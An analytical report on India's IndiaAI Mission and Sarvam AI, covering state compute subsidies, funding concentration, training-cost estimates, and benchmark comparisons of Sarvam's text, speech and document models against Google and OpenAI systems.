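IndiaAI told applicants it would assess proposals monthly, first come, first served, and Sarvam won approval four days before the final deadline. Soket, Gnani and Gan AI followed in May, after what NeGD (2025), the government's e-governance agency, called a "rigorous multi-stage expert evaluation". Eight more organisations joined in September. By August 2026 the government had selected 20 proposals, about 4% of those it received, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Semiconductor and AI Revolution* (2026).

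The criteria favoured companies that would also appeal to investors. According to an earlier NeGD release (2025), they included commercial viability and funding sources, and applicants could combine state support with venture capital. Sarvam had already raised at least $41 million when it applied. By June 2025, Mint's *Sarvam, India’s most-funded gen-AI startup, takes to the Big Tech playbook* ranked it first for funding among India's generative-AI startups, although Krutrim may have raised slightly more equity.

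The government first gives developers grants or computing credits, which it releases as they reach agreed milestones. It gives later support in exchange for shares. Developers keep the intellectual property in their models, according to Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission*, which summarises a minister's reply to parliament in August 2026. The head of the mission has promised that all the language models it sponsors will be open to the public. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs* reports that the promise followed complaints about taxpayers subsidising a closed model.

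Jain and Thakur, in a white paper for the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, list the first 12 organisations and their plans. The table adds the amounts announced for Sarvam, BharatGen and Fractal:

| Organisation | Chosen in 2025 | Planned model size, in parameters | Announced support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | April | 105 billion | ₹246.72 crore |
| Soket | May | 120 billion | – |
| Gnani | May | 14 billion | – |
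| Gan AI | May | 70 billion | – |
| BharatGen | September | 2 billion to 1 trillion | ₹988.6 crore |
| Fractal Analytics | September | up to 70 billion | ₹34.58 crore |
| Avataar | September | up to 70 billion | – |
| Tech Mahindra | September | 8 billion | – |
| Zenteiq | September | 8 billion to 80 billion | – |
| GenLoop | September | 2 billion | – |
| Intellihealth | September | 20 billion | – |
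| Shodh AI | September | 7 billion | – |

Sarvam's amount comes from the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), and the other two come from Entrepreneur. BharatGen's award is four times Sarvam's and half of the ₹1,971 crore the mission budgeted for foundation models. The government therefore did not concentrate its money on Sarvam. But BharatGen is a non-profit, so its case can't show whether a large award attracts equity investors.

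### What Sarvam received

Press reports often put Sarvam's support at 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips and ₹99 crore, much less than the official ₹246.72 crore. TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam’s Open Source Leap in AI* gives both amounts and explains most of the difference. Using the chips for six months cost ₹246.71 crore, and the subsidy was 40% of that, or ₹98.68 crore.

The hourly price this implies is plausible. Six months is about 4,380 hours, so the calculation is:

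**4,096 chips × 4,380 hours = 17.9 million chip-hours**

The full bill works out at about ₹138 per chip-hour, or ₹83 after the 40% discount. activatesignal gives a similar subsidised rate, ₹87.59.

In November 2026, Sarvam co-founder Pratyush Kumar described the support as a 40% discount, according to Asianet Newsable's *Govt Finds No Misuse of IndiaAI Mission Support Given to Sarvam AI*. It is less clear who paid the other 60%. The Press Information Bureau counts the whole bill as support. Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* relays a 2025 report that the government would pay the full computing cost for developers of foundation models and 40% for everyone else. But according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026), grants and equity together cover up to 25% of computing costs.

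The government may have paid the remaining 60% in return for shares. Kumar called the arrangement compute-for-equity in 2025. Free Press Journal, citing The Economic Times, later reported that the government would receive 1% to 2% of Sarvam for its support. The unsubsidised part of the bill, ₹148 crore, is 1.0% of the company's August valuation, and the full ₹246.72 crore is 1.7%, so both fit that range. If Sarvam had paid the ₹148 crore, it would have spent more than 40% of the money it raised in 2023.

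If so, the government's stake might also explain part of the $37 million gap between Tracxn's total for Sarvam and the announced share sales. At the mid-2026 exchange rate, ₹148 crore is about $16 million and ₹246.72 crore about $26 million. Tracxn could have recorded either amount as equity funding, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

Another count also suggests that the announced amounts include more than subsidies. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* (Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan) cites an analysis by ThePrint that found ₹1,058 crore in chip subsidies approved for all foundation model developers up to 8 October 2026. The announced support for Sarvam and BharatGen alone is ₹1,235 crore. Even if Sarvam received only ₹99 crore, the two would exceed ThePrint's total, so BharatGen's award probably includes cash or chips that the government had not yet approved.

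### Does state backing attract investors?

State support can attract private money because investors take it as a sign that experts think well of a company. It can also fund early work that investors can then judge. It may have no effect on private investment if officials choose companies that would have raised the money anyway.

In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) tested these possibilities using US Department of Energy grants to small companies. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, and the budget determines how many receive grants. Companies just above and just below the cut-off should be very similar, so any later difference between them is probably due to the grant.

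A first-stage grant of about $150,000 nearly doubled a company's chance of later receiving venture capital, from 10% to 19%. The effect was stronger for companies that were short of money. Second-stage grants of about $1 million had no clear effect on venture funding. Howell concluded that the first grants worked by paying for prototypes. They were unlikely to have worked by signalling a company's quality, partly because the officials' rankings poorly predicted which companies later did well.

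These percentages can't be applied to Sarvam. Its support was worth up to $26 million, more than 170 times a first-stage grant, and it already had venture investors. Howell also measured whether companies received any venture capital, while the question here is why one company received so much.

The prototype explanation fits Sarvam's history. The company received its chips in the spring of 2025, presented its 105-billion-parameter model the following February and was in advanced talks with investors in March. S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, said Sarvam had built the model with the mission's support. The full computing bill was nearly three-quarters of what Sarvam had raised in 2023, so it could hardly have afforded the same work alone.

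Kumar played down the support in June 2025, telling Mint that government funding was "just incidental" to the company's plans. The newsletter activatesignal took the opposite view, arguing that public computing "de-risks private investment". Neither source is neutral, since Kumar had been facing criticism over the subsidy and the newsletter comes from an investment fund that could profit if the state pays for some of the riskiest work.

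The other early picks' fundraising is evidence against a strong signalling effect. Soket, Gnani and Gan AI passed the same kind of expert evaluation within about a month of Sarvam. Gnani raised at most about $14 million in 2026, and Soket and Gan AI announced no rounds. If government approval by itself persuaded investors, they should have raised more. Being chosen first may have been a stronger signal, but it is hard to believe that a lead of a few weeks brought in $300 million.

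Soket and Gan AI had also shown investors less. Soket's 26-billion-parameter model, EKA-1, appeared only in November 2026, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. Aryan (2026) reported in *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission* that Gan AI, now called Chariot, launched its audio model on 25 November. If finished models attract investors, both companies should find it easier to raise money in 2027, and the prototype explanation will look weaker if they still can't.

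State support probably helped Sarvam raise money by giving it a large model to show, but the effect of that support can't be separated from the effect of the company's other advantages. Its founders had worked on Aadhaar and AI4Bharat, which would have impressed both officials and investors. A test like Howell's would need the evaluators' scores for the 506 proposals, and even with those scores, 20 winners are too few for a precise answer.

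### Why a large model needs money in advance

A developer trains a language model by running text through it and adjusting its parameters to predict the text better. The developer must pay for chips, data and engineers before it has anything to sell. A company that rents models, such as Bolna, usually pays per use, so its bill starts small and grows with its sales.

Engineers estimate the computation needed for training with a simple rule:

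**operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

A token is a piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. Mixture-of-experts models use only a small part of the network for each token, so only the parameters in that part, called active parameters, are counted.

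Soket's EKA-1 is a convenient example, since Financial Express gives both of the numbers needed. The model has 26 billion parameters and trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. If all its parameters are active, the calculation is:

**6 × 26 billion × 7.5 trillion = 1.17 × 10²⁴ operations**

An H100 can do roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second at best, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, EKA-1 would need about 810,000 chip-hours, or eight days on the 4,096 chips that Sarvam received. In 2025 Inc42 gave a global price of $2.30 to $3 an hour for this kind of computing, which would put the cost of the run at $1.9 million to $2.4 million.

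This is surprisingly little, and Gnani or NuPlay could have paid it from a single funding round. But the final run is only part of the expense, because developers also need chips for experiments, failed attempts and further training. Sarvam's allocation would have covered 22 final runs of this size.

Soket's founder, Abhishek Upperwal, told Inc42 in 2025 that besides chips, the company needed "a lot of money" to prepare its data. It had asked the government for ₹14.5 crore (about $1.5 million) in cash as well as chips, and Upperwal was unsure whether the cash would come. A company with no recent private funding could struggle to replace even that amount.

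### The cost of Sarvam's next model

The trillion-parameter model that Sarvam plans to train on 10,000 Blackwell chips is on a different scale. In the summer of 2026 the company expected to launch it within six months. Renting the chips for all of that time means paying for 43.8 million chip-hours:

| Price per chip-hour | Cost for six months | Part of Tracxn's $345 million |
|---|---|---|
| $2.30 | $101 million | 29% |
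| $3 | $131 million | 38% |
| $5 | $219 million | 63% |

The first two prices are the global range from Inc42. They are probably too low because Blackwell chips are faster than the H100 and normally cost more to rent. The $5 price is an assumption, included to show the effect of a higher price. At about $7 an hour, the rent would use up all $308 million that Sarvam is known to have raised in 2026.

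State support could reduce the bill. Krishnan said in November that the government was still backing Sarvam's work on the trillion-parameter model, but it isn't clear whether the 40% discount applies to these chips.

Training the model might take far less than six months on the cluster. Suppose it trains on 20 trillion tokens and each Blackwell chip manages 900 trillion operations a second. Training would then take about five months with a trillion active parameters, but about eight days with 50 billion. A mixture-of-experts model could therefore have a trillion parameters in total and still be fairly cheap to train, and Sarvam could use the remaining time for experiments or serving customers.

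Even the lowest rental estimate is almost twice the $54 million that all the other Indian-language companies raised in 2026. But it is small compared with what American companies spend and raise. activatesignal reports that Google is investing $15 billion in one data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam, India, more than 40 times what Tracxn says Sarvam raised. The hub will serve many products, so the amount isn't a training budget. OpenAI raised $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $345 million every 17 hours.

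Kumar expects computing costs to keep favouring well-funded companies. "For us, it's very clear that this is going to be a capital game," he said in an interview that Outlook Business quotes. In his view, more computing brings more users, then more revenue, then more funding. So far, investors have had to supply nearly all the money for this cycle. Sarvam's revenue in fiscal year 2026 would have covered less than 5% of the lowest rental estimate.

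Cost explains the size of Sarvam's round well, since nobody can rent 10,000 chips with the sums that voice-agent companies raise. It doesn't explain as well why no other model developer raised even $20 million or $30 million, which would pay for several training runs like EKA-1. Investors may have doubted that India has enough customers for two large models. A second developer would also have to spend heavily to reach many of the same banks and ministries.

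### What Nvidia and HCLTech gain

Nvidia can benefit from Sarvam's growth even if its shares in Sarvam never become valuable, because the data centre's owner has to buy the chips from Nvidia. Nvidia's $25 million investment is about a fifth to a quarter of the estimated rent for those chips at $2.30 to $3 an hour, and most of that rent would go to the owner.

Indian developers can also use other chips. Krishnan said the mission had offered Google's TPU processors and chips from AMD, according to NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI*. Zenteiq trained two of its models on TPUs. Nvidia therefore has a reason to keep the country's largest private developer as a customer, and much less reason to invest in a company that rents finished models.

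HCLTech wants to sell Sarvam's technology to its clients and can charge them for installing and adapting the models. Outlook Business reports that HCLTech will also contribute engineers and software and help Sarvam expand beyond India.

One developer with a broad range of models is more useful to HCLTech than stakes in several small ones, because HCLTech can train its staff on one set of products and offer clients a single supplier. It might also pay a higher share price than a venture fund would, because it expects to earn money from its own services too.

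The two companies supplied $175 million of the known $308 million, so their motives help to explain why the funding was so concentrated. Both had reasons to prefer a developer that uses many chips and can serve large clients. They could have made that choice without state approval or a belief in sovereign AI, although each of these could make governments more willing to buy.

### One national developer or several

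The best argument for backing one developer is that dividing chips among too many makes large models impractical to train. If the government had divided Sarvam's 4,096 chips equally among the first 12 organisations, each would have had 341. A run like EKA-1 would then take about 100 days instead of eight, and each experiment before it would take 12 times as long.

Skilled people are scarce too, and a company with a large cluster can attract them more easily. Financial Express reported that when Sarvam announced its trillion-parameter plan, it also named as an adviser Devendra Chaplot, who had worked at Mistral and the American startup Thinking Machines Lab.

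Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue that subsidising a few selected companies won't create an industry. They say India also needs companies that make chips, data, applications and security products, and a policy that lets many of them experiment and fail. They cite ThePrint's finding that developers of foundation models received 83% of the approved chip subsidies, while researchers and students received 0.8%; some researchers were awarded ₹18.

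The criticism that researchers receive too little is convincing, but it isn't a strong argument against funding large models. Researchers and students received about ₹10 crore. The government could double that with 1% of what it gives the model developers, so it can fund both.

A national developer may also pursue business that has little to do with why the state supports it. In November 2026 Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that sells access to models from several developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Critics objected that a company chosen to reduce India's dependence on foreign technology was selling Chinese models. Kumar answered that the service runs on chips Sarvam obtained privately. Krishnan saw no misuse of state support and said AI companies need revenue.

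Krishnan's defence is reasonable as far as the subsidy is concerned. The models run in India, which keeps customers' data in the country, and the income could help pay for Sarvam's own research. But if Sarvam found it more profitable to sell other companies' models than to train its own, a government that had backed nobody else would have few alternatives. Payments tied to milestones reduce this risk, as do open models, which others can continue to develop.

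The Indian government has selected 20 proposals and promised more support to BharatGen than to Sarvam, while private investors have put most of their money into Sarvam. If Sarvam failed, other publicly funded work would remain, but no other Indian-language developer would have comparable private capital.

The next phase of the mission could spread state support to more companies or reinforce Sarvam's lead. Krishnan said more than 200 companies had shown interest in it. He also said the government was working on subsidies for running finished models, and startups already in the programme would not have to reapply. Such subsidies would be worth most to the companies with the most users, and Sarvam already had more than two million chatbot interactions a day in June.

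## Competition from global models in Indian languages

Tracxn expects competition from global companies to shape the field's next phase. According to Das, Tracxn argues in its report that these companies are moving into the language gap that Indian startups were founded to fill, and that they compete most directly with the product tier. The differentiator tier may be safer because its value lies in business workflows and customer relationships.

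As evidence, Tracxn cites the growing number of Indian languages Gemini supports and a benchmark OpenAI built for such languages. Both are signs of interest in the market, but the argument also depends on global models being good enough to replace Sarvam's and on Sarvam's customers being willing to switch.

### OpenAI's IndQA benchmark

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a set of 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life, on subjects from food to law. The questions are in 12 languages, as Tracxn reports, but two of those are English and Hinglish.

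OpenAI recruited 261 Indian experts, including journalists, scholars and artists, to write the questions in languages they speak natively. For each question, they also wrote an ideal answer and a list of criteria worth different numbers of points. An AI model grades each response against the list. If the criteria are worth five, three and two points, a response that meets only the first two gets 80%.

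OpenAI tested candidate questions on GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5, and kept only those that most of these models answered badly. At launch, GPT-5 scored 34.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.3%, according to Adda247's *IndQA*. Because the questions were chosen to be hard, these scores don't measure how often the models fail ordinary requests in Indian languages. They are also a weak basis for ranking the two models, since OpenAI warns that its selection may have put its own models at a disadvantage.

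OpenAI said it would share IndQA results for future models, but a year later none appear to be public. The launch scores can't include Sarvam's two large models, which Sarvam presented three months after the benchmark's launch. IndQA is good evidence that OpenAI wants to improve in Indian languages, but it doesn't show how much its models have improved or whether they are ahead of Sarvam's.

### Text

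Sarvam's models are hard to compare with others because Indian developers report results on different tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that no Indian-language benchmark had become standard among these developers. But two academic groups have tested Sarvam's models against Google's, and Google's did better both times.

*L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), from L3Cube Labs in Pune, tested six models on 3,471 factual questions about India. In English, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 86.9% correctly, GPT-5.4 Mini 60.1% and Sarvam's 30-billion-parameter model 48.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had generated and checked the questions, which may have helped it.

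For Indian languages, the group compared only Sarvam's model and Gemma 4 31B, a model of similar size that Google lets anyone download. Gemma led in all nine languages by 17 to 28 percentage points. In Hindi, Gemma scored 66.9%, higher than its English score, and Sarvam's model scored 38.6%.

Another Gemma model graded the answers, so the grading could have favored Gemma. However, Gemma also beat Sarvam's model in English when the group only checked whether the correct words appeared in the answer. A more important limitation is that the test measures factual knowledge, and a model can produce good Hindi and still give the wrong date for when a law took effect.

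*VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), from Georgia Tech and the University of Texas at Austin, tested five models on language closer to everyday conversation. Its 578 items, in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, have meanings that are partly implied. For example, a Tamil mother who tells departing guests to wet their hands and go is inviting them to stay for a meal. All five models missed this, and Sarvam's interpreted it as advice on hygiene. Gemma 4 31B did best overall, ahead of Sarvam's model, which has 105 billion parameters and special training in Indian languages.

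Neither group tested the closed models from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic in Indian languages. *IndicParam* (2025) tested them in languages with little data, where Gemini 2.5 averaged 59%, GPT-5 45% and Claude 4.5 43%. No model scored above 53% in Bodo or Santali.

Sarvam is much further behind in general ability. Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) cites August scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gave Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model an estimated 11.9 out of 100, compared with 63.1 for Claude Opus 5. None of the nine tests behind these scores is in an Indian language, so the scores matter much less to a bank that needs to understand a complaint in Tamil than to a company that wants help with programming.

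### Speech

Sarvam does better in speech. Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, which divides the number of wrong, missing and added words by the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% if a system adds many words.

The largest comparison comes from IIT Madras and Josh Talks, an Indian media company. Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *Voice of India*, tested 14 systems on 536 hours of unscripted telephone conversations in 15 languages. These are some of the word error rates; the averages in the last row are calculated from the results for all 15 languages:

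| Language | Sarvam Audio | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o Transcribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 5.0% | 6.0% | 33.9% |
| Bengali | 6.1% | 8.5% | 44.9% |
| Tamil | 14.2% | 15.7% | 64.2% |
| Odia | 14.0% | 20.9% | 72.5% |
| Bhojpuri | 20.9% | 18.4% | 49.0% |
| Average of 15 | 13.9% | 16.4% | 65.0% |

Sarvam is far ahead of OpenAI's system but only slightly ahead of Gemini. Even Sarvam makes many mistakes in Bhojpuri. Shivam (2026) points out in *Global AI models struggles with Indian languages and dialects* that a service with an error rate of 20% to 30% may record names, numbers or instructions incorrectly.

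The test is not completely independent of Sarvam, because Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar also co-founded AI4Bharat, the IIT Madras group that helped build the test. *Vimarsha* (Bhogale, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a later test, has closer ties, since two of its authors work at Sarvam. It used field recordings and noisy internet audio in 22 languages. AI4Bharat's free Indic Conformer came first, with Sarvam's systems close behind and Gemini 3 Pro well behind them on the field recordings. When a telephone rang in the background, Sarvam's Saaras system had error rates of 80% to 89%, while others stayed below 30%.

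Sarvam's advantage is smaller in tests by other groups. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026), a paper from the developers of a competing speech model, reports that Gemini 3 Flash and Sarvam's Saaras v3 both had an error rate of 14.5% in Hindi. Gemini was slightly better in Bengali and Gujarati, and Sarvam was better in Assamese and Malayalam.

*Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) found that on Telugu recordings about farming, Google's speech service had an error rate of 33.2% and Sarvam had 46.5%. In Odia, the error rates were 35.8% for Sarvam, 37.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.7% for Google's speech service.

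Sarvam transcribes telephone speech better than some global systems, but Google is close enough that the better choice may depend on the language and the recording. GPT-4o Transcribe is an old model, so its results may understate what OpenAI can do today.

### Documents

The evidence on reading documents is weaker, because the main results for Sarvam in Indian languages come from its own test and its Hindi lead over Gemini 3 Pro is less than one percentage point. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam Vision* reports results on 20,267 samples from documents in 22 languages. In Hindi, Sarvam read 95.9% of words correctly, Gemini 3 Pro 95.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 93.1%.

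In an outside test, some global models read printed Hindi well. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (Singh, 2026) compared ten systems on how closely their output matched the original text. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82.2, but GPT-5.5 scored only 58.5, about the same as EasyOCR, a conventional text-recognition program.

Krutrim's engineers got a similar result when they tested their own document reader against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Designing Production-Scale OCR for India* (Faraz, Kolla and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini was best in eight of nine Indian languages and Krutrim's system was best in Telugu.

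### Why some scripts cost more

Model companies usually charge by the token, so a text that breaks into more tokens costs more to process. Developers build the tokenizer, the program that splits text, from a large sample of writing, and letter sequences that are common in that sample get their own tokens. Most samples contain little Odia, the main language of the state of Odisha, so older tokenizers break Odia words into very small pieces, sometimes smaller than a single character.

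Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted the tokens in 2,009 English sentences and their translations. For every token of English, the same content needs this many tokens:

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

Suppose a company runs a customer-service chatbot on GPT-4o that handles 100,000 chats a month. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that this would cost ₹56,640 (about $600) in English. In Odia, the bill would be about five times as high:

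**₹56,640 × 5.01 ≈ ₹284,000**

The same Odia chats would cost about ₹5,100 on Sarvam's model. Token counts explain only part of the difference from GPT-4o, which costs 16 times as much as Sarvam's model even in English. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 mini is closer in price, at about ₹9,400 in English and ₹47,300 in Odia.

Newer models have narrowed the gap considerably for the larger languages. The tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and also uses for GPT-5 cut the extra tokens Hindi needs compared with English from 378% to 57%. Odia still needs many extra tokens, and Santali needs slightly more than before. Hinglish in Latin letters needs only about 28% more tokens than English, so many people who type Hindi on a phone are hardly affected.

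The three researchers work at Havon AI, which has developed its own tokenizer, but they compare public tokenizers and have released their code. They couldn't include Gemini or Claude because Google and Anthropic don't publish their tokenizers.

### Users and revenue

Global companies already have far more Indian users than any startup in Tracxn's data is known to have. Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground* cites estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India in May 2026, Gemini 229 million and Claude 72.3 million. Many people use more than one of these assistants, so the figures can't be added together.

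User numbers in India are still rising. In November 2026, OpenAI's managing director for India said ChatGPT's audience there had doubled since January, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). Claude had only 13.3 million users in India in December 2025. Google also has the advantage of owning Android, since about 81% of Gemini's users worldwide run the app on it, according to Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market*.

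Few of these users pay. *India witnesses 16% of total global downloads of Gen AI apps* (Das Gupta, 2026) reports that Indians spent only $48 million on AI apps in 2025, less than 1% of the world total. Spending has since grown quickly. Dhruvaraj reports that from April to June 2026, Indian consumers spent about ₹112.8 crore on ChatGPT, still little more than ₹1 a month per user, and about ₹62.2 crore on Claude.

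Claude's app alone took in more from Indian consumers in those three months than the ₹45.1 crore Sarvam earned from all its customers in fiscal year 2026. The app figures seem to leave out what Indian businesses pay Anthropic and OpenAI directly. But Sarvam was growing fast and may have earned much more in the spring of 2026 than its revenue for the previous year suggests.

Consumer apps are a different market from the one Sarvam mainly serves, so data on developers may be a fairer comparison. Business Today found that American models handled 51% of India's traffic over seven months on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. Chinese models handled 43%, and models from all other countries, including Sarvam's, handled the remaining 6%. Sarvam also sells directly to customers, so its share of the whole business market could be higher.

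Sarvam's 87% share of funding for Indian-language startups excludes its largest competitors, so the company could still have a small share of the market for AI in Indian languages.

### What Sarvam can offer instead

Sarvam can succeed without winning over ChatGPT's users if banks, insurers and government bodies have reasons to prefer it. One possible reason is that Sarvam runs its models in India, which appeals to customers who don't want their data to leave the country. In July it launched a service for running models on Indian computers, and it is working with HCLTech on a $1.5 billion data centre in Odisha.

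However, another company can offer local hosting without building any models. Sarvam already sells access to Chinese models on Indian machines, and an Indian cloud company could do the same with Gemma. Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* describes a Gemma-based Sarvam product that translates all 22 official Indian languages. Open models like Gemma therefore help Sarvam as well as its competitors.

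Sarvam's low prices are a clearer advantage. Work that costs $10 on Claude Opus 5 costs about seven cents on Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, according to Business Today. The cheaper model may be good enough for simple tasks, such as reminding a customer about a payment. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download and run, scored 24.1 on the same index, twice Sarvam's score.

At such low prices, Sarvam also needs a huge volume of work. At the rate in the chatbot example, 100,000 Hindi chats bring in about ₹4,700. Sarvam would have to handle nearly 10 billion such chats to match its revenue for fiscal year 2026. It probably makes more from voice agents and large contracts than from cheap text.

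Sarvam's best technical case is in telephone speech, at least in languages such as Odia where it has done well in several tests. This capability is also useful to its existing customers. Dhruvaraj reports that Sarvam powers voice services in ten languages for Aadhaar and that SBI Life Insurance is introducing Sarvam's conversational platform for 80 million customers.

Government contracts offer the strongest protection from foreign competitors, because a ministry can choose an Indian supplier even if a foreign model scores higher. The US export order gave ministries another reason to do so. But this protection depends on policy, and it does little to help Sarvam sell to private companies that can choose Gemini.

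### Are application companies safer?

Better global models can help a company that pays to use them. Bolna chooses a model for each call, so it can switch to Gemini if Gemini becomes better at Tamil. But a developer that has spent years on its own Tamil model may lose customers. According to activatesignal, Bolna also knows how Indian callers interrupt and when to pass a call to a person, knowledge that a better general model doesn't automatically provide.

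Being able to switch models gives Bolna more of an advantage over model developers than over other application companies, which can rent the same models. If the price of a model falls, several voice companies will benefit, and banks may demand lower prices from all of them. Bolna's best protection is probably its connection to a customer's records and other software, because replacing it would take the customer time and effort.

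Foreign companies sell these applications too. activatesignal names Vapi, LiveKit and VoiceRun as makers of similar voice software and expects better-funded American competitors to enter India eventually. Vapi's $50 million round in May 2026 was almost as large as the year's total for all companies on Tracxn's list except Sarvam. A global model developer could also sell its own business agents and charge less for the underlying model than Bolna pays, but it would still have to adapt the agents to Indian calls.

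Tracxn's argument is therefore right about better models but weaker about competition in general. A company that sells access to a text model is more exposed to Gemini than one that checks a bank's calls. The call-checking company may still lose the bank to a rival, and most rivals can rent the same models.

The tiers are also an unreliable guide to individual companies. Tracxn puts Gnani in the product tier, but a bank that has connected Gnani's voice agents to its own systems may be slow to replace them. NuPlay is in the safer tier, yet its investment in the Axon models could lose value if a cheaper global model handles Hinglish just as well.
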